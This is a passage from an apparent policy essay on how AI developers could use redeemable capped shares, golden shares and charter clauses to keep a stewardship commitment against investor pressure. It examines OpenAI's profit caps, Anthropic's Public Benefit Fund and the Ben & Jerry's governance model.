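| Conversion | The right to exchange preferred stock for common stock | Defeats a return cap |
| Liquidation preference | Their money back before common holders are paid, if the company is sold or wound up | Can coexist |
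| Board seats | Some of the directors | Can coexist if investors cannot outvote the stewards |
| Protective provisions | Vetoes over major steps | Can mostly coexist |
| Drag-along | A way to make other holders vote for a sale | Defeats the commitment |
| Redemption | Their money back after a set date, on request | Can coexist if a missed payment does not give them control |

Preferred stock without conversion would be a capped investment, because the company owes its holder a fixed amount. Conversion removes the cap. Suppose a venture firm pays $40 million for preferred stock that converts into 40 percent of the company. If the company sells for $1 billion, the firm converts and gets $400 million. Weiss describes this as the result investors hope for, and the liquidation preference as their safety net. The preferred stock also votes as if it had converted, so the firm has 40 percent of the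 votes from the first day. To keep a return cap, the company has to remove conversion or allow it only into another capped class without votes.

Under one version of the liquidation preference, investors get their money back and then share in the remaining proceeds until they have received a set multiple of what they paid. This multiple resembles a return cap, but investors can exceed it by converting to common stock if that would pay them more.

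The model board has one director for the lead investor, one for the other investors, one for the founders, the chief executive, and one or more outsiders. If there is only one outsider, that person decides any dispute between the investors and the founders. A company can keep a stewardship commitment with an investor on its board, but the stewards or a mission trust should choose most of the directors. The model also lists decisions that need an investor director's personal approval, such as dismissing an executive, changing the main business or selling important technology. With that power, one investor could stop an AI company from replacing a chief executive who had neglected safety. Purpose's fundraising guide, *Investment today, steward-ownership tomorrow*, suggests offering investors an advisory board or a right to be consulted instead.

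Most protective provisions resemble the approvals that investors already have under the golden share charters. However, one standard veto stops the company from buying back other stock without the venture investors' consent. A venture firm that joined later could use it to block the company from redeeming a purpose-aligned fund's shares. The usual exception, for shares bought back from departing staff at no more than cost, should cover a steward's voting shares, but the company would need to negotiate another exception for the fund.

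A drag-along obliges founders and preferred holders to vote for a sale once the board, a set share of the preferred holders, or both have approved it. An optional clause also lets those investors make the company start looking for a buyer. Similarly, registration rights can let holders ask the company, three to five years after investing, to register their shares for sale to the public, which can amount to demanding an IPO.

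The holder of a golden share could still veto the sale, but founders who had signed a drag-along would have promised to vote for it. A company could make the drag-along depend on the golden shareholder's consent, but that would leave the investors with very little, so deleting the clause is simpler.

### Redemption for the investor and for the company

Redemption in a venture term sheet gives the investor a way to exit the investment. Under the NVCA's wording, a set percentage of the preferred holders can ask for redemption after a certain date, and the company pays the original price, sometimes with unpaid dividends, in three annual installments. MoFo ScaleUp's *Ask a MoFo*, a law firm's guide for founders, explains that investors want either to recover their money if things go badly or to push the company to sell or go public by a certain time. They rarely exercise the right, but they can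 threaten to do so to get changes in how the company operates. The firm says redemption rights are rare in US venture deals and somewhat more common in later rounds that include other kinds of investors.

A steward-owned company wants redemption for the opposite purpose, to become independent of its investors once it succeeds. Suppose the company in which the venture firm bought its 40 percent stagnates and is worth $60 million. The stake would be worth only $24 million as common stock, so the firm would rather have its $40 million back. If the company is worth $1 billion, the firm keeps its stake. If the company instead held a call right, letting it buy the stake back at five times the original price, it would not use that right at a value of $60 million, but at $1 billion it could pay $200 million for a stake worth $400 million.

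The standard term sheet gives the company a right to buy back founders' shares at cost, but no such right over investors' shares. The right over founders' shares lapses month by month as the founders stay, whereas a steward's duty to give up voting shares on leaving must never lapse.

One charter can include both a put right and a call right, but the remedies for a missed redemption need careful drafting. Laster mentioned board control as one remedy in ThoughtWorks. The NVCA notes that unpaid investors may also ask for the right to approve the company's cash spending. At an AI developer, even this apparently milder remedy could let investors decide whether the next model gets trained.

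Even without such remedies, a duty to buy back shares can threaten a company's independence. Natalie Reitman-White, who helped lead Organically Grown Company into its purpose trust, writes in a guide from Purpose (2019) that the old structure had created "burdensome repurchase obligations" and put the company at risk of acquisition. An AI company could face the same risk if it cannot afford its redemption schedule.

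### A $60 million sale

Suppose a purpose-aligned fund holds $10 million of redeemable shares with a claim to five times their price (5x), or $50 million, whether the company redeems them or is sold. A venture firm later invests $40 million with an ordinary preference of one times its money (1x). Before redeeming any shares, the company is sold for $60 million, perhaps to another steward-owned company if its charter permits that.

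| Order of payment | Purpose-aligned fund | Venture firm | Common holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's 5x claim ranks first | $50 million | $10 million | $0 |
| The 5x and 1x claims rank equally | $33 million | $27 million | $0 |
| The venture firm's 1x claim ranks first | $20 million | $40 million | $0 |
| Both have equal 1x claims | $10 million | $40 million | $10 million |

In the first row, the venture firm invested four times as much as the fund but gets back only a fifth as much. It would recover all its money only if the price reached $90 million, compared with $50 million under equal 1x claims. Any venture firm that reads the charter will see this and ask for changes to the first deal before it invests.

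The fund can refuse, because Delaware law gives a series of preferred stock a separate vote on a charter amendment that would harm that series but not the other preferred stock. The fund may also have a veto over new shares that rank equally with or ahead of its own. But the company needs the venture firm's money, and if the company runs out of cash, it will never redeem the fund's shares.

As a reasonable compromise, the fund could keep its 5x claim on redemptions from earnings and accept a 1x claim on a sale. This also fits the stewardship commitment better, since a fund that can collect $50 million from a sale may prefer that to waiting ten years for redemptions. In the last row, however, the remaining $10 million goes to common holders, so founders and staff with common stock would gain from a sale. A steward-owned company could avoid this by promising that remainder to a charity.

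The venture firm will also care about redemptions while the company is running. The fund's $50 million is more than the firm's whole investment, and the firm wants its money to go into new models and staff. It may insist that the company pay for redemptions only out of profits, or postpone them until the company has a certain amount of cash. Each delay lowers the fund's annual return. The founders and the fund would therefore do better to agree in the first deal how much stock issued later may rank ahead of the fund's shares and when the company may pause redemptions.

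### Capped money first, later or alongside

Issuing redeemable shares from the start gives the cleanest structure, because every investor accepts the cap and the lack of votes before paying. It also makes raising money hardest, as Marleen Vogelaar found at Ziel. Shapeways had eight investors while she was there, including the leading venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Union Square Ventures. At Ziel she offered a structure she called "similar to an equity loan", with repayments from cash flow after five years. According to Thomas, her three backers were Borski Fund, Hatzimemos / Libby and Newark Venture Partners.

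Making clothes on demand is a different business from 3D printing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the terms. But Thomas reasonably expects founders without Vogelaar's record to find it at least as hard. He also thinks investors who want a repayment schedule may prefer a secured loan, which gives them similar payments and a claim on the company's assets if it fails. Even investors who share the mission often want a guaranteed board seat, according to research he cites.

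Raising ordinary venture money first and doing a buyout later makes the early rounds easier but the later change harder. Purpose's guide warns that holders of all the voting rights must consent before a company can adopt steward-ownership, so a shareholder with a handful of votes can block it. Delaware law creates a similar problem because new transfer restrictions do not bind holders who refuse them.

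The guide therefore advises founders to keep all the votes if they can, avoid broad vetoes, and tell investors plainly that there will be no sale. It also advises raising no more than they need, because in Purpose's experience entrepreneurs tend to raise too much, and every extra euro adds to the cost of the eventual buyout. It also suggests reversing the usual drag-along by giving the entrepreneurs the right to decide by themselves to adopt steward-ownership. This would prevent a lone objector from blocking the change, provided the investors accept the right when they invest.

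The buyout price remains a problem. If the company is worth $1 billion, buying out the venture firm's 40 percent stake costs $400 million. Purpose recommends fixing the return in advance or tying it to a measure such as cash flow, but a fixed return requires the investor to accept a cap on its gains.

An AI company's valuation can rise far faster than the company can save to buy back its shares. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in its September 2025 funding round to $965 billion in its May 2026 round (Peterson, 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*). Even after allowing for the new shares sold, an early stake became more than four times as expensive to buy out in under nine months.

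A company could sell capped, redeemable shares to a purpose-aligned fund and uncapped, non-voting shares to a venture firm. This can protect control if the company leaves out drag-along rights and a golden share blocks a sale. But the venture firm would still want the highest possible valuation, and it would receive part of the return the fund gives up.

Suppose the fund's $10 million would have bought 10 percent of the company as ordinary stock, while the venture firm has 40 percent and common holders have 50 percent. If the company is worth $1 billion, the fund's stake would be worth $100 million without a cap, but the 5x cap limits it to $50 million. The other $50 million goes to the remaining holders in proportion to their stakes, so the venture firm gains about $22 million and the common holders about $28 million. Nearly half of what the fund gives up for the mission therefore goes to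 the venture firm, which made no such sacrifice. The company could instead direct the $50 million to a charity by issuing it a separate class of shares, though the venture firm would probably pay less for its own shares as a result.

For an AI company that needs venture money early, the most practical course may be to settle voting control first and leave some returns uncapped until it can afford a buyout. Purpose's guide allows this order because it treats the cap as essential only once a company converts to steward-ownership. But the company may never be able to afford the buyout, which would leave it with locked votes and its stewards under permanent pressure to raise the valuation.

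### Staff share options

Start-ups often pay less than large companies and make up for it with share options, which let staff buy shares later at a price set when they receive the options. In the NVCA's model, a quarter of the options vest after a year and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. The company often enlarges its option pool just before the investment, so that existing holders bear the dilution. Weiss argues that unlimited gains are crucial because they let a company with little cash compete with large technology companies for the best people.

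Options on capped stock are much less attractive. Suppose an AI company has earned $100 million since it began. If the golden share charters' limit on staff dividends is set at 10 percent, its staff can have received at most $10 million in total, and an engineer with 1 percent of the staff shares at most $100,000. An option on 0.1 percent of an ordinary start-up worth $1 billion would be worth about $1 million, less what the engineer pays for the shares. Capped stock also pays nothing before the company has earnings.

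Some employees will accept capped shares. Sharetribe's staff did, though few of them expected a fortune, and the researchers in Ries's story wanted a guarantee that the company would not sell out. A leading AI developer competes for people whom its rivals can make very rich, so it would probably need to pay higher salaries, leaving less cash for computing or redemptions. It could also give staff a higher cap than investors. Leaving staff shares uncapped would keep the recruiting advantage but create a large group inside the company with a personal interest in a sale or an IPO. Under the golden share model, some of those people may also hold the votes.

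Weiss also objects that people whose gains are capped have less reason to give up money now for a larger reward later, so they may oppose safety spending that pays off only in the long term. The objection applies to investors too, and it is plausible for somebody close to the cap who wants to be paid soon. But a cap also reduces the reward for rushing out a risky model in the hope of an enormous valuation, and that may matter more for an AI developer.

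### No known AI case, and OpenAI's consulting venture

No AI company is publicly known to have issued redeemable shares, or raised money from a purpose-aligned fund, to secure a stewardship commitment. A small company may have done so unnoticed, since charters are public but few people read them. The closest cases Weiss discusses are OpenAI, which capped returns and put a nonprofit in control, and Anthropic, which gave a trust power over its board.

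*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) proposed that a perpetual purpose trust hold a golden share in an AI developer, with a committee chosen by lot from the public or elected by those affected. The share, which is still only a proposal, could outvote all the others, so it would be much stronger than a veto over a sale.

The recent AI deal most similar to a redeemable share had a commercial purpose. In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which sends engineers to help businesses use AI. OpenAI (2026) announced more than $4 billion of investment from 19 firms, led by the private equity firm TPG, and said it would own a majority and keep control. The announcement did not mention the investors' returns, but according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026), they have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5 percent and a cap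 on their profits. Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026) adds that they may leave after five years and that OpenAI guarantees the gain. The level of the cap is not public.

Axios describes the 17.5 percent as a gain, while Quartz (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, and The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* call it an annual return. On $4 billion over five years, a single gain of 17.5 percent would be $700 million, whereas 17.5 percent a year, compounded, would be about $5 billion. Peterson declines to treat the figure as annual. The annual version seems more likely, because a total gain of 17.5 percent is only 3.3 percent a year, a low guarantee for private equity firms to negotiate.

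If the rate is annual, DeployCo's terms closely resemble those of a redeemable share. At 17.5 percent a year, money grows almost exactly fivefold in ten years, so DeployCo's investors would earn about as much as holders of shares with a 5x cap who were paid in full after a decade. But DeployCo's investors have a promise from OpenAI, while Ziel's get nothing if Ziel earns nothing. A steward-owned start-up has no rich parent company to make such a promise.

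The investors also have other reasons to take part. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) reports that both AI companies wanted more business customers before going public, and the private equity firms own many businesses that could use the technology. The consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company also invested, and may learn about OpenAI's plans. Weiss's general criticism of profit caps applies here. A cap has little effect on an investor who expects to benefit in another way, such as through early access to technology or a commercial contract.

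Anthropic set up a similar venture that month with $1.5 billion, but holds only a minority stake, equal to those of lead investors such as Blackstone. Axios mentions no guarantee or cap in that deal. The comparison suggests that OpenAI offered a guaranteed return partly in exchange for control. DeployCo shows that large investors will accept a cap and a minority position when somebody else covers their losses. It is not evidence that they would do so to protect a mission, because the votes they gave up went to OpenAI, and nobody promised that DeployCo would never be sold.

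### What sought-after AI founders can demand

Investors have given some AI founders a great deal of control without any guarantee. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) describes the reported terms for Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. The company was seven months old and raising $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation. Murati would have one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined, and the founding team's shares would carry 100 times the usual votes.

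*When Everyone Wants In*, a 2026 note from the law firm Goodwin, reports that founders in the most competitive AI deals now ask for several such terms at once, often in their first large round. They may get a majority of the board, ten votes per share, and their own veto over mergers and later funding rounds. But Goodwin stresses that this is happening in only a narrow part of the market, and that terms favouring investors remain standard elsewhere.

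These founders could probably get the voting terms that a stewardship commitment needs, but the terms they negotiate have other purposes. They may keep control after they stop working at the company, whereas a steward gives up the votes on leaving. In some deals, investors can veto a sale only if it would return less than a set multiple of their money. This makes lucrative sales easier, and those are the sales a stewardship commitment has to prevent. Some founders also negotiate set times at which they can sell some of their own shares, so they gain personally from a high valuation.

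Investors who are willing to give up control may not be willing to give up a sale. Don Butler of the venture firm Thomvest told Garfinkle that an investor in Murati's company could expect at least to get its money back, because a company like Microsoft would probably pay one or two billion dollars to hire the whole team. The investor was also buying a chance to own part of the next Google. A golden share would threaten the investor's ability to recover its money through a sale, and a return cap would remove the chance of a Google-sized gain. Founders with this much bargaining power might still get both terms, but no known AI deal has tested this.

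Their power also has limits. OpenAI could not get the price it first wanted when it reportedly raised $11 billion in November 2026. The round valued the company at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), below the $1.4 trillion it had originally sought (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Weiss argues that investors who control the money or computing power a company needs next can influence its directors even without votes. Garfinkle expects that founders will have to earn their unusual control again in each round, and that investors will bring back ordinary terms if the company's performance is mediocre.

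## How terms change as the company's valuation grows

An AI company has to negotiate its terms with investors again in later funding rounds, usually at a higher valuation. New investors may accept lower return caps because they take less risk. The mission's stake in the company, or its power over the board, may grow when the valuation passes a set threshold. Both changes tighten the terms for investors. But large investors may use their leverage to loosen the mission terms, and they gain more from doing so as the company becomes more valuable. All three changes can happen at the same company, and the evidence for each is different.

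### The cap an investor needs

Suppose an investor puts $1 into a company that either succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, which has a probability of p, it pays the investor M dollars after T years. If it fails, it pays nothing. The average payment is therefore p × M. The investor wants a yearly return of r, and $1 that earned r every year would grow to (1 + r)^T. The investment is worth making only if p × M is at least that much, so the lowest acceptable cap is:

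M = (1 + r)^T / p

| | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Required yearly return (r) | 25% | 20% |
| Years until payment (T) | 7 | 5 |
| Chance of success (p) | 10% | 50% |
| What $1 must become on average | $4.77 | $2.49 |
| Lowest acceptable cap (M) | about 48x | about 5x |

Most of the fall in the cap comes from the higher chance of success, which alone would have lowered it to about 9.5x. The lower required return and the shorter wait account for the rest.

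An early investor who receives 48 times their money after seven years has earned about 74 percent a year rather than 25 percent. The cap is this high because it also has to make up for losses on investments that fail, as in Makkonen's arithmetic for a fund.

The formula assumes that every success pays the full cap and every failure pays nothing. If half of the later round's successes paid only twice the investment, the investor would need a cap of about 8x on the others. If the investor recovered half its money from each failure, a cap of 4.5x would be enough. Delay makes a bigger difference, raising the required cap to more than 12x if payment takes ten years instead of five. Sharetribe's slow repayment suggests that delays are easy to underestimate.

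The two sides also have to agree on the company's chance of success. Founders who put it at 80 percent will think a cap of just over 3x is fair, while an investor who puts it at 50 percent will refuse anything below 5x.

A more basic problem is that valuation is a poor measure of risk, because it depends on how much success would be worth as well as how likely it is. If investors decide that a successful AI company would be worth ten times what they had thought, its valuation may rise tenfold while its chance of success stays at 10 percent. A new investor then needs the same cap as before. A higher valuation justifies a lower cap only to the extent that it reflects lower risk.

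A lower multiple is not always stricter for investors. Ignoring dilution, a 100x cap on shares bought at a company valuation of $1 billion is reached at $100 billion, while a 5x cap on shares bought at $100 billion is reached at $500 billion.

### What investors gain if the cap goes

Once the cap limits their payout, investors who already hold capped shares have more to gain from removing it as the company's valuation grows. Suppose an investor paid $10 million for 10 percent of the company, with a 5x cap, and later rounds do not dilute the stake. The cap makes no difference until the company is worth $500 million. At $5 billion, the stake is worth $500 million, but the investor can receive only $50 million. Removing the cap would give the investor the other $450 million.

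If later rounds had halved the stake, the gain would still be $200 million. An investor who readily agreed to the cap when the company was worth $100 million therefore has a strong reason to fight it once the company succeeds.

In a steward-owned company, that $450 million would otherwise stay in the business or go to a charity, and a charity seldom takes part in negotiating a funding round. Suppose the company urgently needs $200 million for computing power. The investor could offer the money as a gift if the company removes the cap, and still come out $250 million ahead. The managers would get their data centre, and they might also gain from the removal if they hold capped shares.

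OpenAI (2019) anticipated part of this problem when it announced its capped returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. This rule restrains directors who want the money for themselves, but it does little about a director with no stake who sincerely believes the company will fall behind without the investors' money.

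The two pressures affect different investors, so they do not cancel out. A company might persuade new investors to accept a 5x cap in the same year that its first investors ask it to abolish caps.

### OpenAI's caps from 2019 to 2025

Sharetribe sold its capped shares in a single round, so its example can't show whether caps fall as a company grows. OpenAI has a longer record, but parts of it are based on rumour, and much of the rest became public through a lawsuit.

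OpenAI described the 100x cap on its first investors' returns as "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. For an investor who required a 25 percent annual return and expected to wait seven years, a 100x payout would justify investing at just under a 5 percent chance of success. TechCrunch suggested at the time that 10x or 20x might have been enough, but on the same assumptions investors would have needed a chance of about 48 or 24 percent. Those were high odds to expect of a laboratory with around 100 staff and no plans for commercial products.

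Investors also could not know how long they would wait for a return. OpenAI hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people across a wide range of tasks, and only then work out how to earn one. If the wait were 20 years, a 100x return would equal about 26 percent a year, even if success were certain.

OpenAI's remark about later rounds was a non-binding forecast, since it negotiated the cap separately with each investor. The multiples do seem to have fallen. Weiss mentions a rumour that Microsoft accepted a 20x cap on the $1 billion it invested in 2019. A forum comment, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the 2021 cap as "single digits now".

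Better evidence came out in May 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a January 2023 Microsoft memo with a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about 7x. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives the same figures. If the rumour about 2019 is right, the first $1 billion invested accounted for $20 billion of the target, and the other $12 billion was capped at 6x.

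A 7x cap fits the formula with a required return of 20 percent, a wait of seven years and an even chance of success. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the target in similar terms. When Musk's lawyer called it "not bad", Nadella replied that the lawyer should write down 92, or zero, or negative. But according to the lawyer, the 2023 agreement also gave Microsoft exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's intellectual property and let it place 20 engineers inside the company. An investor who gets these rights as well as a capped return can accept a lower cap, so the risk had probably fallen less than the drop from 100x to 7x suggests.

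By 2023 the terms were also becoming more generous to investors. Microsoft's target would rise with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20 percent a year until OpenAI met it. The forum comment cites 2023 press reports of the 20 percent increases, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. The memo later confirmed the increases for Microsoft.

The formula partly justifies such an increase, because each extra year of waiting raises the cap an investor needs by exactly r. But the increase moved the cost of delay from the investors to the nonprofit, which would receive only what was left over.

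David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, told the court that the claims had grown so large that OpenAI had to make $275 billion to satisfy them all under the 2023 agreement. The nonprofit held one of these claims, worth $6.08 billion, which was 100 times the agreement's valuation of the intellectual property it had contributed. Of the first $275 billion, the nonprofit would get about 2 percent and Microsoft a third. Schizer added that the annual increases would reduce the remainder, which was supposed to be the nonprofit's main reward.

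How much the increases mattered depends on when OpenAI paid. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time of the trial. Suppose it could have paid out that whole sum.

| Terms | Capped claims | The nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 caps, before any increase | $275 billion | $583 billion |
| The same caps after five increases of 20% | $684 billion | $183 billion |
| 26% of ordinary stock, as OpenAI agreed in 2025 | None | $222 billion |

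The calculation leaves out inflation and the investors who arrived after 2023, and it assumes that every claim, including the nonprofit's, rose by 20 percent a year. It also assumes that OpenAI would have been worth as much with the caps, which its investors would dispute. On these assumptions, five years of increases would have cost the nonprofit more than exchanging its rights for 26 percent of the stock. Even under the original caps, the nonprofit would have been better off with the stock at any payout below about $363 billion.

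OpenAI removed the caps soon afterwards. It raised $6.6 billion in 2024, less than a year after a board crisis showed how much it depended on Microsoft and its own staff. Reuters, which Weiss cites, reported that the money was contingent on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the investors' profit cap within two years. I know of no clearer case of investors using their leverage against an AI company's mission terms.

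OpenAI's first plan would also have taken control away from the nonprofit. After public protests, a revised plan in May 2025 kept some of that control but reportedly still removed the caps. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that all its shareholders now held the same kind of traditional stock, which gains value in proportion to the company's success. Weiss says only that this could mean the caps were gone, but Luciano-Adams reports that direct stakes replaced the profit-sharing agreement.

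Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the change. At a valuation of $852 billion, that stake is worth $230 billion, which is $138 billion more than Microsoft's original target. This is the same kind of gap as the $450 million one, but much larger, although two annual increases in the target would already have closed about $40 billion of it. Nadella testified that Microsoft could have expected a larger stake if OpenAI had become an ordinary company instead of a PBC, so in his view Microsoft had made a concession too.

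OpenAI's forecast of lower multiples seems to have held for about four years, until investors asked for no cap. Lower risk can explain why the multiples fell, but not why investors wanted to abolish them. They more likely asked because OpenAI needed billions of dollars and they could buy uncapped shares elsewhere.

Large investors do not always gain more control as a company grows. Weiss describes the usual pattern, in which investors gain board seats round by round and may end up with a majority. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned IPO, describes a different arrangement. A trust whose powers grew in stages can now choose most of the directors, and the company's strategic business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have no votes. Those shares generally turn into voting stock when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The partners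 may also have had their own reasons to go without votes, such as antitrust concerns. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board amid antitrust scrutiny.

### Stakes that grow with the share price

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, holds its 26 percent stake and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if the company meets a condition. OpenAI has said the Foundation will get significant additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but has not said how much. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the stock at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and the rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. These holdings make the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to the headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit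 Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025.

Those figures imply a company worth about $540 billion. A tenfold rise over 15 years would take it past $5 trillion and require growth of almost 17 percent a year. Until then, the warrant adds nothing to the Foundation's percentage, which shrinks whenever OpenAI issues shares to others. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received little at first and then every dollar above the threshold. It now receives about a quarter of every gain, and may eventually receive more through the warrant.

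The Foundation's wealth may grow with OpenAI's success, but its power over the company doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points to a special share that lets the Foundation control OpenAI's board even if it sells its whole stake. OpenAI also calls this share Class N, although it does the opposite of Anthropic's non-voting Class N.

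Anthropic is not known to have capped its investors' returns, so it had no excess to send to a nonprofit. Instead, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced in October that the company would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic gives AI's effects on workers as an example of what it could address. At May's $965 billion valuation, the initial 5 percent would be worth about $48 billion.

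Anthropic filed for its IPO eight days later, and the filing sets out the rule in more detail. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an explainer from a site built with Anthropic's AI model, quotes the relevant passages. The first milestone is 50 percent above the IPO price, and each later one is 50 percent above the one before. To meet a milestone, the shares must have closed above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and their average closing price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it, so a brief surge will not count. The fund could hold about 7 percent of the company at 1.5 times the IPO price and about 9 percent at 2.25 times. A tenfold rise would pass five milestones and could increase the fund's stake to about 14 percent.

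Other shareholders would hardly notice the dilution. If the share price rises 50 percent, issuing 2 percent more shares still leaves them with a gain of about 47 percent, whereas a return cap takes all further gains from an investor who reaches it. The small dilution probably made it easier for Anthropic to announce the plan just before asking the public for money.

It is also a weak commitment, because the board "may, in its discretion" issue the extra shares. A company under pressure from its new public shareholders could pass one milestone after another without issuing any. One safeguard is that the trust chooses most of the directors who will decide.

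The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for it, the board decides what the fund distributes, and the shares may be donated to a third party or sold. Anthropic has therefore set the shares aside but has not yet given them away. The OpenAI Foundation is at least a separate organisation, although Musk's lawyer pointed out that all but one of its directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

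*Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that neither company has decided who will choose the beneficiaries or how open the process will be. Anthropic has promised more details. It filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, while the offering was still pending, so the milestones did not yet have a starting price.

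### Writing the steps into the first charter

OpenAI's forecast and Anthropic's discretionary 2 percent both left the tightening to a later decision. A company could instead write it into its first charter. This clause is an invented example:

> Once the share price reaches 5 times the price in the first funding round, the return cap on new shares can be at most 20 times their issue price. Once the share price reaches 25 times the first-round price, that limit falls to 5 times. The holder of the golden share may approve a higher cap for a single round.

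The clause uses the share price because a company's total valuation rises whenever it raises money, even if each share is worth no more than before. It tightens the terms for later investors without changing the caps on earlier shares. The first investors have some reason to support it, since smaller claims for later investors leave more cash to redeem the first investors' shares. Later investors have no say when the clause is written, but they can refuse to invest.

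Suppose the share price has risen fivefold, and investors want 25 percent a year for six years and estimate a one-in-four chance of success. They need a cap of about 15x, which the clause allows. When the price reaches 25 times the first price, they want 20 percent a year for five years and estimate an even chance of success, so they need a cap of almost exactly 5x. Then a competitor releases a better model, and they lower their estimate to 30 percent. They now need more than 8x, but the limit is still 5x. The company has to persuade the holder of the golden share to allow a higher cap, borrow the money or go without it.

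A fixed schedule of return caps depends on a guess, made years in advance, about how risk will fall as the price rises. Negotiating the cap separately in each round avoids that guess, and OpenAI apparently lowered its cap from 100x to single digits this way. But investors can also negotiate to raise or abolish the cap, and they do so when the company needs their money.

Private companies also have no daily share price, and usually set one only in funding rounds. Managers who want to delay reaching a valuation threshold can raise money through SAFEs or convertible notes, which put off setting a price. A new investor may also pay a high price for shares with extra rights, which could trigger the clause even though the older shares are worth less. Anthropic avoids these problems by waiting until it has a public listing and months of trading. A company that stays private would need an independent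 valuer.

Large steps can also give investors a reason to stop short of a threshold. If passing $10 billion would cost them $1 billion at once, they would rather sell at $9.9 billion. Anthropic's steps of 2 percent are too small to give investors much reason to do this. A clause could also give a mission trust another director at each threshold. Investors would have less reason to resist this because it would not directly take any money from them.

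The case for setting terms in the first charter is stronger for shares the company has already sold than for shares it will sell later. Nobody can know what cap a new investor will need in five years, so the charter might set only a high maximum and leave the rest to negotiation. But holders of capped shares will predictably want the cap removed if the company succeeds, so the charter should require the consent of someone who gains nothing from the removal and does not depend on the next funding round for a salary or a budget.

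## How such commitments are undone

Requiring an outsider's consent to changes can protect the terms of a charter, but a company can abandon its stewardship commitment without changing those terms. For example, it might merge into another company or yield when its staff threaten to leave.

### Five routes and who can block them

| Route | Clause that blocks it | Who could enforce the clause |
|---|---|---|
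| Amendment by vote | A veto over the protected terms | The veto holder or a stockholder |
| Waiver by the veto holder | A duty to refuse, in a trust agreement or contract | Whoever that document names |
| Merger or transfer of assets | A veto that expressly covers both | The veto holder, preferably before the deal closes |
| Leaving PBC status | A veto, or a larger majority set in the charter | The veto holder or a stockholder |
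| Pressure from staff, suppliers or lenders | None | Nobody |

In Delaware, the board normally has to approve a charter amendment before the stockholders vote on it. The amendment then needs a majority of the votes, unless the charter requires more. If a charter requires an 80 percent vote for some decision, removing that requirement also takes an 80 percent vote. An amendment that lacks a required vote is generally void, and a stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to declare it void. But a high threshold does not stop stewards who hold all the votes and agree with each other, so the golden share gives a veto to somebody else.

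That veto holder can consent to a sale. The Purpose Foundation's charter requires it to refuse, but a company's staff or customers ordinarily could not sue to enforce another organisation's charter. Thomas's proposed voting trust lets any stockholder sue a trustee who consents. This safeguard would still fail if every stockholder wanted the sale, so the trust agreement should also give an outsider, like the enforcer in Open Collective's plan, the right to sue.

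A merger can replace a company's shares with new ones under a different charter. Delaware courts treat a merger as legally separate from a charter amendment, so a veto over amendments alone may not cover it. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court let Avatex's preferred shareholders vote on a merger because the company's charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A golden share needs similar wording. It also needs to cover deals short of a sale of the whole business, since an AI developer could keep its offices and computers but give another company an exclusive licence to its best model.

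Until 2020, Delaware required a two-thirds vote to leave PBC status, and a charter can also restore that requirement. Leaving ends both the directors' duty to balance and the stockholders' right to sue over it.

No clause blocks the last route, because a charter limits what the company may do but cannot make an engineer stay or a supplier renew a contract. Lenders have more formal power, because a company that cannot repay them may end up in bankruptcy, where a court can approve a sale of its assets over the stockholders' objections.

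### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and became its only shareholder. To get the deal, it agreed to unusual terms. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), describes them. Unilever filled two of the eleven board seats. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could have an independent director removed. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways they reasonably thought would damage its integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

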